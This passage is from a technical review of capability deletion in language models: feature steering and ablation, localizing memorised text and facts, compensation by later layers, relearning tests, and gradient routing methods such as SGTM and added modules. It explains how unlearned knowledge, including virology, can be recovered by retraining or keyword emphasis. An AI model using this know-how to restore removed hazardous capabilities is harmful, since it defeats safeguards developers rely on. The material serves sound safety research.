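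### Separate effects that still spill over

The side effects do not appear to come from features interfering with each other, where raising one changes what another does. Mueller and colleagues steered with two features separately, added up the changes, and compared the total with the change from steering both at once. The total predicted the combined change almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder they tested, even with strongly correlated concepts.

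Features can have additive effects without being selective. Suppose feature A raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of past tense by 1, while feature B raises the log-odds of past tense by 3. If neither feature changes the other's effect, steering with both raises the log-odds of past tense by 4. The features are separate in that sense, but using A to change sentiment also changes tense.

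Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot establish that two mechanisms are independent by showing that their parts do not interact, and must instead change one mechanism and observe the model's output. This weakens a common argument for clean deletion, which says that deleting the units for virology will spare immunology if the units for immunology are different. The virology units may still contribute to immunology directly.

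### Features that detect a concept and features that control it

Mueller and colleagues chose features by how well they tracked a concept in the text the model was reading. The steering may also have been poor because these are the wrong features for changing what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which track concepts in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect what it writes.

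To tell the features apart, the researchers listed the 20 tokens (words or word pieces) that each feature's direction would most favour if the model turned it straight into a prediction. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce a token on the list when researchers strongly amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

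One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer favoured words for hair and had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced fluent sentences that mentioned hair.

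Arad and colleagues measured input and output scores for 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in between tended to score low on both. When the researchers kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of on-topic words in the steered text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. The benefit persisted when they looked only at later layers, so it did not come just from discarding the early ones.

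They also tried the method on AxBench, a steering benchmark on which sparse autoencoders had done poorly. Discarding features with low output scores raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of a nine-billion-parameter model, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at a later layer. AxBench had reported 0.19 and 0.14 for autoencoders at these layers, so part of the improvement over the published results did not come from filtering. Prompting the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07.

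*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods on several tasks and also found that choosing the features with the highest statistical association scores did not give the best results. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that the autoencoder had often split a concept into several features and the highest-scoring ones were only some of them.

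The distinction between input and output features matters for ablation because CInfoM and similar scores measure only what a feature detects. A low output score means that the feature does not directly promote the words on its own list, but ablating it could still have an effect. Later layers may use an early virology detector to work out an answer that contains none of those words, in which case ablating the detector could do more damage than ablating an output feature. Arad and colleagues amplified features rather than ablating them, so their results do not settle this.

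Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen by gradient attribution, which quickly estimates how much the final probe's reading would change if a feature were ablated by setting its activity to zero. These features had much larger effects on their target concepts than the original ones but were slightly less selective, probably because the method rewards large effects and does not penalise side effects.

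### From steering to ablation

Steering a feature to five times its recorded maximum changes its activity more than ablating it does. If the feature's activity is within that maximum, ablation lowers it by at most the maximum, while steering raises it by at least four times as much. When the feature is inactive, ablation changes nothing, but steering still raises it to five times the maximum. Ablation should therefore usually have smaller side effects than those Mueller and colleagues measured, and a smaller effect on the target. If the model responds roughly in proportion to the size of the change, the ratio of side effects to target effect would stay about the same, but a model driven far outside its normal range may not respond in proportion.

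Strong steering can also produce changes that have little to do with the feature. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how a four-billion-parameter model represents the character it is playing. They steered the model with features and with random directions, and a language model judge compared the outputs with unsteered ones. Of the 50 random directions tested at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 changed the text consistently enough to pass the test used for the real features. Most of these changes were hard to characterise, and none made the model revert to its default assistant character, as some real features did. For the four-concept experiment, a comparison with random directions of the same strength would show how much of the change in unrelated concepts came from the size of the perturbation rather than its direction.

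Danilov and colleagues chose steering because ablating a single feature had rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They saw this in a preliminary check, but give no figures. They suggest two reasons. The autoencoder may have split the concept among several features, so the others still carry it. The model also reads the same information at several positions in the text, so it can recover at one position what the researchers removed at another.

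The researchers conclude that ablation understates a feature's role, which is a good reason to prefer steering when trying to find out what a feature does. It also means that if a developer ablates a feature to delete a capability, the capability is still there, however well the feature matched its label.

The developer would have to ablate many features together, perhaps ten or more for a concept as simple as tense, at every position where they are active. Ablating each feature has its own side effects. If these add up as neatly as they did when Mueller and colleagues steered with pairs of features, the developer could measure each feature's effects separately and estimate the total damage in advance. That estimate would come from interventions, and the disentanglement score would contribute little beyond a list of features to try.

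## Deleting units found after training, and retraining to test the deletion

Most developers who want to delete a capability already have a trained language model, so they first have to search for the units that hold that capability. They then set those units to zero, or retrain their weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. A disentanglement score could guide the search, but only if finding the right units makes deletion work better.

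### Searching for memorised text

Text that a model can recite word for word is a convenient target for deletion because it is clear what should be removed. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, first checked whether search methods find the right neurons. They took sentences about things that became widely known only after the models were trained, and trained each sentence into a random 0.1% of a model's neurons while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The best method they tested learns which neurons to switch off so that the model can still recite the sentence with as few neurons on as possible. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the 0.1% of neurons this method ranked highest included 46% of the right ones, and the top 0.5% included 82%.

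Chang and colleagues also tested about 500 passages that the same model had memorised during ordinary training. Zeroing the top 0.5% of neurons in nearly every layer made the model lose 57.7% of the target passage on average and 14.7% of the other memorised passages. Zeroing random neurons made it lose only 0.2% of the target. When they zeroed only the top 0.1%, the model lost 29.2% of the target and 3.8% of the others, so the larger deletion about doubled the damage to the target but nearly quadrupled the damage to other passages.

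In a second model, deleting the neurons for one passage often impaired recall of related passages. Deleting those for one postal address impaired recall of other addresses, and similar confusion occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The search may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages, in which case no search could isolate the neurons for just one.

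The simplest method ranked neurons by how active they were on the passage, adjusted for the size of their outgoing weights. It removed 26.8% of the target and 8.1% of the others. A method that estimated each neuron's effect on the recitation removed more of the target (32.3%) and less of the others (4.9%). Ranking by activity is cruder than a disentanglement score because it ignores how a neuron responds to other text, but the result fits the earlier evidence that what a unit responds to is an imperfect guide to what it does in the network.

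### Does finding a fact help to change it?

Facts are harder to locate than recited passages, because a model can express the same fact in many ways. Researchers often look for them with causal tracing. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". In one example, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activity a few layers at a time to see which layers raise that probability again.

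Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts to layers in a model with six billion parameters, then edited the weights at a range of layers to replace each fact with a false one. If location matters, edits should work best in the layers where tracing placed the fact. At the layer that editors normally use, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

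The edits' average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other models, editing methods and measures of success, so the limited variation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Editing is also easier than deletion. Changing an answer only requires making the signal for the new answer stronger than the signal for the old one, which can stay in place.

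Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested removal instead, and chose which neurons would store the facts so that they knew the location without searching for it. They trained a model on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, then taught it the remaining 10% by changing only the outgoing weights of a random tenth of its neurons. They then tried to remove that last 10% in two ways, letting the unlearning method change either only the neurons that held the facts or only a different random tenth.

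Knowing the true location barely changed the balance between forgetting and retention across four unlearning methods and two models, and none of the differences was statistically significant (all *p*-values were above 0.3). In a separate experiment, three published search methods did worse than choosing neurons at random.

The design suggests a narrower conclusion than that location is irrelevant. When the method could change only the wrong tenth, the weights that stored the facts stayed unchanged. The model stopped giving the answers because something else now blocked them, and further training might remove the block. Lee and colleagues measured what the model produced straight after unlearning, so they could not tell a blocked fact from a deleted one.

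### Compensation by later layers

A model can also recover part of what it lost without any retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they calculated how much its own output added to the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

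For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the preferred word's score by less than the layer had contributed to it. The expected drop was at least as large as the contribution, and larger if later layers depended on the ablated one. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often raised its own contribution. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that had contributed 10 points to a word's score would lower the score by only about 3.

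This model showed the behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random units during training, which could teach a network to cope with missing parts.

Some of the apparent compensation may be part of a model's normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The reversal occurs on nearly all text, even when nothing has been ablated, and it grows stronger when the previous layer writes more strongly. Suppose one layer adds 10 points to a word's score and the next takes 3 away. Ablating the first layer also removes the correction, so the score falls by 7 rather than 10.

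When other units compensate for a deleted unit, it looks less important than it is, so a developer who ranks units by the damage from deleting each one alone may overlook a unit that has a backup. This may be one reason why zeroing neurons one at a time did not give Chang and colleagues the best list of neurons to delete together.

Unlike relearning, compensation happens within a single run of the network, with the remaining weights unchanged, so any test on the forget set straight after ablation already includes its effect. Relearning changes the weights, and such a test doesn't show how quickly it would happen.

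### The relearning test as a procedure

If a model improves after retraining on the deleted material, the improvement could simply be fresh learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by retraining on some of the deleted facts and testing on others. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another. Divide them at random into a retraining set and a test set. Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing.
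2. Apply the deletion method to both sets.
3. Retrain the altered model on the retraining set alone. Deeb and Roger made six passes through it.
4. Measure accuracy on the test set after every pass, with several training settings, and keep the best result, since an attacker would also keep the best version.
5. Repeat with a different part of the data as the test set, and average the results.
6. Give the original model the same retraining, to show how high accuracy could go. Do the same with a model that never learned the facts, to show how much of the result is guessing or fresh learning.

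Birth years show why the division works. You can't infer one stranger's birth year from another's. If retraining a model on the first stranger's birth year enables it to give the second's, its weights must already have contained the second year, and retraining only undid whatever stopped the model from using it.

Deeb and Roger checked this with invented names and random birth years. After retraining, a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test set, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. Part of the gap probably comes from keeping the best of many results.

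They also wrote the material for deletion as plain text but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method that only blocked one style of answer would fail.

### How much came back

Deeb and Roger tested three deletion methods on facts that an eight-billion-parameter model had learned in its original training, including the years of historical events. The first, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on text containing the facts to be deleted. The second trained the model to predict that text less well while continuing to train it on other text, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

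They report a recovery rate above 88% for every method. This rate is the altered model's test accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining brought back most of the historical dates even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%.

Even complete deletion can leave a recovery rate above zero, because the altered model can still guess some answers correctly. If the original model scores 80% and the altered model scores 25% by guessing among four answers, the rate is 25/80, or 31%. Deeb and Roger had to teach the model the random birthdays before deleting them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on these birthdays, which may be close to complete removal.

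The birthdays result is also a reason for caution about experiments that add knowledge to a finished model and then remove it, as Lee and colleagues did. Deeb and Roger suspect that such late additions are superficial and easy to reverse. A method that deletes these additions may fail on knowledge from the original training.

To check that the test could detect hidden knowledge, they built a model certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to stop giving some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

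Poor recovery in this test does not prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method blocked each fact in a different part of the network, unblocking some facts would not help recover the rest.

Some knowledge can be recovered after deletion without retraining or otherwise changing the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six deletion methods on three language models and found that they seemed to work by disrupting the model's focus on keywords in the prompt. Emphasising those keywords recovered much of the knowledge.

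### Concepts that return after pruning

Deeb and Roger changed weights throughout a model or across whole layers. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, came closer to using a disentanglement score to choose what to delete. They trained small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models.

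The table shows F1 for all kinds of names. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 passes of retraining | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
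| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's collapse and quick recovery are weak evidence that the deletion was shallow. The model had needed only three passes to learn the task in the first place, so recovering most of it in two is not much faster. The retraining data also contained what Lo and colleagues had removed, so the experiment can't separate recovered knowledge from fresh learning. DistilGPT2 ended up better than it had been before the deletion, so it must have learned something new.

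The results straight after removal are better evidence of selectivity. In DistilGPT2, removing the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names did much less harm than removing random ones. In DistilBERT, the harm was severe but not specific to place names, as F1 fell by about 95% for place names and by 96% for all names together. Removing half of a network is drastic, and a smaller deletion might have been more precise. Still, this ranking did not identify neurons in either model whose removal affected only place names.

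### Does the right location make a deletion last?

Lee and colleagues found that location made no difference to a model's answers immediately after unlearning, but it may still affect how easily the answers return. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to edit, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. Causal tracing selected parts by their effect on the final answer. The alternative was to edit the layers where the model looks up the fact. The researchers found these layers by training probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer and picking the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply.

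Researchers edited the sports that models associated with 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained the models on half of the correct answers and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten answers came back when they chose what to edit by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when they edited the lookup layers. Guessing among the three sports would give about a third, so 20% is weak evidence that anything had survived.

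Probes could still recover the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing. Probe accuracy was lowest after edits to the lookup layers.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose units by what they encode, since Guo and colleagues used that information. But they looked for where the information first appeared, which a disentanglement score does not measure. A later unit could encode the sport just as purely but only pass it on. The relearning evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one editing task on three models, with at most 32 athletes in each test set. On another dataset, retraining recovered nothing, regardless of which parts the researchers had edited.

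In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test in which they knew which weights stored the information to be deleted. They took profiles of fictitious people from an existing dataset, with email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, and trained them into chosen weights of two language models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. They used masks, a technique from gradient routing, so that training on each group's profiles changed only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured whether deletion methods changed the right weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

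For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. The researchers supplied a fourth method with the location of the data, and it scored 0.915, but the two methods were almost equally good at stopping the model from giving the addresses.

The difference appeared after retraining. Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on questions about other people, then asked them for the deleted details of 100 people, up to 200 times each. The method that used the known location leaked the fewest email addresses, but it was no better than the best existing method for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

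Its advantage may come partly from its training objective, which also differed from the others. Lee and colleagues controlled for this better by changing only the location. Retraining their two sets of models would show whether choosing the right location makes a deletion last.

### Two ways for an ability to return

These experiments suggest two explanations for recovery. One is that the models never lost the knowledge. In the models that Guo and colleagues edited by causal tracing, early layers still contained the original sport, but later layers no longer output it.

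The other explanation is that the deletion did remove the knowledge, but the remaining units could easily relearn it. Lo and colleagues found that the neurons that came to represent a removed concept had often responded to something similar before, and they call such neurons "primed". These neurons then encoded a blend of their old concept and the new one, and tended to be in earlier layers than the ones removed. For instance, a neuron that already responded to the names of organisations might need little training to respond to place names as well. It would then respond to both concepts, so a disentanglement score computed before the deletion would no longer describe the network.

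The two explanations predict different results when the retraining facts and the test facts are independent. If the knowledge stayed in the weights, retraining can restore facts that were absent from the retraining data. Primed units can learn only what the data contain, so the model might quickly learn the birthdays in the retraining set but would still perform at chance on the others. The high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger measured therefore suggest that the knowledge stayed in the weights.

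### Relearning as a cost

A network can always relearn a capability, so seeing one return after retraining proves very little. Deeb and Roger make a related criticism of measuring relearning time. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can tell whether relearning in 100 training steps means that the knowledge was hidden or that it was gone.

This problem does not arise with independent facts such as random birthdays. If the model recovers the facts in the test set after retraining, the deletion failed, so the relearning test can give a nearly yes-or-no answer.

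Capabilities are different, because learning part of a skill helps with the rest. Deeb and Roger say their method does not cover capabilities, and give coding as an example of a skill that is hard to divide into independent halves. Guo and colleagues had this problem even with simple facts. When they changed the sport of every basketball player in their data, retraining on half the players taught the model to answer "basketball" for the other half too. They concluded that relearning was not a valid test in that case.

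The best available way to judge whether a capability was deleted is to measure how much retraining it takes to recover, compared with a model whose training data was filtered to exclude the subject. Suppose a tester retrains both models on some topics within the subject and tests them on others. If the model with deleted units improves by 30 percentage points and the filtered model by 10, about 10 points of the improvement can be attributed to new learning. The other 20 suggest that something survived the deletion. The tester can also compare how much data each model needs to reach the same score. If the model with deleted units needs 1,000 examples and the filtered model needs 10,000, recovering the capability takes only a tenth of the data needed to learn the subject from the beginning.

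Such figures depend on how thoroughly the tester searches for effective training settings. Deeb and Roger examined a method designed to make retraining difficult, and after a wider search they recovered as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model. A tester who had tried only one setting might have reported that retraining was harder than it would be for an attacker who tried more.

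Boglioni and colleagues also doubt that developers will always be able to find stored data after training, since a model may not keep it in any one place. For sensitive data, they suggest it may be better to confine what the model memorises to chosen parameters during training.

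## Training a network to keep a capability in chosen units

In gradient routing, the developer chooses the units before training, uses labels on the training data to direct the capability into them, and ablates them afterwards. The developer doesn't have to search the trained model for the capability, so this approach doesn't need a disentanglement score to select units.

Training compares a network's prediction with the correct answer and calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would alter the error. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so training on a virology paper can normally change any weight in the model. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these changes according to the example's label. The whole network may still help predict the text, but only the chosen weights learn fully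 from it.

### Masking the activity of units

Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, applied the mask to the activity of units. If *a* is a unit's activity and *m* is the mask for the current example, the unit passes on

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

Here stop(*a*) has the same value as *a*, but the training software treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. The sum always equals *a*, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. The weights that feed the unit update normally when *m* is 1 and don't update on the example when *m* is 0. A negative *m* reverses the update, which makes the unit worse at predicting the example.

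In the digit experiment described earlier, a new decoder given only the half of the code meant for the digits 5 to 9 had an average error of 0.32 on the digits 0 to 4, compared with 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9. This separation required both routing and a training penalty on large values in the code. Without the penalty, and with a separate training decoder for each group of digits, the new decoder's errors were 0.09 on the digits 0 to 4 and 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9. That half of the code had not been trained on the digits 0 to 4, but it still held enough information to reconstruct them, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. With the penalty but no routing, the error was 0.13 for both groups.

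For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. In the children's story experiment, they added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. They then trained the model on all the stories, but for words typical of forest stories they weakened or reversed the updates to the original neurons in those layers. They applied this masking fully to "tree", partially to "bird" and not at all to "the". Finally, they deleted the added neurons and trained the model briefly on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

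A control model went through the same steps without routing, and deleting its added neurons had almost no effect, so routing was responsible for the loss of skill at forest stories. Routing more data also made the model worse at predicting ordinary stories, and samples from the ablated model contain broken sentences even when the prompt is unrelated to forests. When every forest story had a label, data filtering made the skill hardest to restore by retraining. After a correction for this general damage, Expand, Route, Ablate was only about as robust to retraining as the post-hoc method RMU.

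### Selectivity that appeared only after repair

The same researchers then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token. An increase of 0.1 means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average.

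| Text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Ablation alone hurt the model's performance on ordinary text slightly more than on virology, so it was not selective. This was probably because all the neurons, including the 80 in each layer, had been trained on ordinary text, so the model depended on them for everything.

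The difference appeared after Cloud and colleagues trained the ablated model on about 4 million tokens of ordinary web text and then on two virology passages. On virology, the probability of the correct token was then about 17% lower than before ablation, but on ordinary text it was only 3% lower. The gap remained when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to produce those tokens.

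This evidence is weaker than it looks because the repair used ordinary text. Performance on ordinary text would probably have recovered more than performance on virology whichever neurons the researchers had deleted. Deleting 80 unrouted neurons from the same layers of a comparison model, then repairing it in the same way, would show how much of the gap came from routing. The repair also used only two passages, which is a very mild attempt at recovery.

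### Masking the weights

Shilov and colleagues found that masking a neuron's activity, as the original method does, protects its incoming weights, which determine when it is active, but not its outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the model's shared channel. Forget data can therefore still change what the kept neurons add. The mask also interrupts the backward calculation for earlier layers, which disrupts training more widely.

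Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), calculates every gradient normally and then sets the gradients of all the kept weights to zero before the update. It treats three groups of training data differently:

- On examples labelled as forget data, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the forget units learn.
- On a sample of examples confidently labelled as retain data, the forget units are off, so the other units learn to work without them.
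- On everything else, training proceeds as usual.

The second rule addresses the problem in the virology model, where the kept units had never worked alone. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the original method at every level of general performance.

### How 144 million tokens counted as 965,000

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues returned to their bilingual stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, and trained a model with 64 million parameters. After ablating its forget units, they measured how well it still predicted Spanish. They also trained a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish. By interpolating between these models, they estimated that an ordinary model would need 965,000 Spanish tokens to do as well as the ablated one:

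leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

The kept units therefore learned about as much from the unlabelled Spanish text as an ordinary model would have learned from 0.7% of it. If a filter had missed the same stories, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model trained on the filtered data would learn from them normally. At this model size, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, had higher leakage.

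The figure may understate what the kept units could do. It depends only on how badly the ablated model predicts Spanish, so any general damage from ablation makes leakage look lower. Ablation can also make the probabilities of Spanish words extremely low, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting each token's baseline probability, but not when measuring leakage.

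### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

A more realistic test used 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and a model with 254 million parameters. Articles that a topic classifier labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for these articles. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment.

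The table gives each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and the environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they trained for the same number of steps, with more of those steps on general subjects. SGTM removed the most biology. It harmed the neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but considerably more than the weak filter did.

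Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The RMU model took 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 350 each. Each step included about 260,000 biology tokens, so undoing RMU took 13 million biology tokens and undoing SGTM took about 92 million.

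The SGTM model was slightly worse on general subjects than the filtered models, which might by itself have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers compared it with versions of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when they were as weak on general subjects as the SGTM model. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as weak filtering did. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which the researchers interpret as a sign that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. SGTM still took much longer to relearn biology than RMU did.

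Another reason for caution about the claim that biology was kept in the chosen units is that the SGTM model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before ablation. It had never learned the subject well, so most of the apparent deletion was a failure to learn. A looser variant set aside 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles update the embeddings and the neurons' outgoing weights throughout the model. Its biology penalty rose from 30% before ablation to 88% afterwards. This increase is better evidence that ablation removed an ability the model had, although the ablated model kept more biology than the filtered models did.

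### Adding a module for each subject

Roland and colleagues kept the ordinary network as a core and added a small block of neurons, or module, for each subject in every layer. Where an ordinary layer would apply one block of neurons to its input *h*, theirs computes

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a probability that the developer sets. On general text the core always learns, and sometimes a random module is switched on as well, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.

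The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core's block. One training run produced a model that could serve users with different permissions, while filtering would have required five runs.

Their measure of success, the compute ratio, is the source of the percentages quoted earlier for filtered models. They fit a curve to an ordinary model's loss during training,

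*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants. They then read the curve backwards to find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss as the model being tested, and divide that by the step corresponding to the ordinary model's final loss. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in this ratio. If *α* is 0.1 and *s*₀ is 0, a loss 5% above the ordinary model's final loss gives a ratio of 1.05^(−10), or 0.61. If *α* is 0.05, the same difference gives 0.38.

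Roland and colleagues also tested MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on the data to be forgotten while preserving its predictions on other data. In another alternative, they trained the core on general text only, froze it, and then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each subject. The table gives compute ratios for small models trained on children's stories. The last column shows the best result after retraining on 128 stories from each removed topic.

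| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The modules closely matched filtering, both before and after retraining. MaxEnt looked somewhat effective at first, but retraining restored the removed topics almost completely. The 800-million-parameter models showed the same pattern on real text, where retraining used up to 200 passes through 512 sequences from each removed subject, about 1.3% of that subject's training data.

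Adapters did about as well as modules at that size, so a developer with complete labels may not need gradient routing to confine a capability. Training a core without the forget data and adding the capability later has much the same effect. Modules worked better when several were on at once, because combining adapters generally lowered performance on each subject.

Roland and colleagues tested whether a module held the network's capability in its subject by multiplying the module's output by a factor they raised gradually from 0 to 1. The compute ratio for the subject rose steadily to about 1, and performance on general text barely changed.

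### How strictly the other units must be protected

In the 800-million-parameter model, the core learned from forget data in half of the updates. Complete isolation was therefore unnecessary, and it also had a cost. Roland and colleagues measured this on the children's stories by varying the probability that the core learned from a forget story:

| Probability | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
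|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn from everything made the model better at everything, including what the developer wanted to remove. Ablation still lowered performance on the removed topics, because the modules had learned part of the skill, but retraining restored nearly all of the lost performance. The researchers chose intermediate values, 0.3 for the story model and 0.5 for the larger model.

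A second setting controlled how often a module was on during general stories. If a module was always on, the core came to depend on it, and its compute ratio on general stories fell to 0.79 when all the modules were off. If the modules were never on, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on. Intermediate settings gave about 0.93 with or without a module on. This supports the explanation that ablation hurt the first virology model's performance on ordinary text because the kept neurons had never run without the removed ones.

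### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Both data filtering and module ablation left larger models further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which also help with virology, whereas large models learn more of what can be learned only from virology text.

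Larger models also recovered less when retrained, but every model was retrained on the same amount of data, 512 sequences. Based on the proportions in the training data, that is about a fifth of the virology text the smallest model saw, but only about 0.2% of what the largest saw. Some of the improvement therefore reflects that retraining was a relatively weaker attack on larger models. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

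### How unlabelled data ends up in the same units

A developer with perfect labels could filter the data instead. The main argument for gradient routing applies when labels are imperfect, and it relies on absorption, which means that unlabelled forget data tends to train the same units that labelled forget data already trains.

A simple example is a model with two weights, *w*F in the forget units and *w*R in the kept units. Its prediction is *w*F + *w*R, the correct answer is 1, and both weights start at 0. Labelled examples update only *w*F, while unlabelled examples update both equally. If half the examples have labels and the training steps are small, *w*F grows twice as fast as *w*R. Learning stops when they add up to 1, with *w*F at 2/3 and *w*R at 1/3, so ablating *w*F leaves a third of the skill. A filtered model would have only *w*R and learn the whole skill from the unlabelled half.

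Cloud and colleagues propose that something similar happens in real networks. In their account, labelled examples create features in the forget units that also help to predict unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so other units are trained less strongly to learn the same thing. The features may also strengthen themselves, since unlabelled examples that activate them will train them further.

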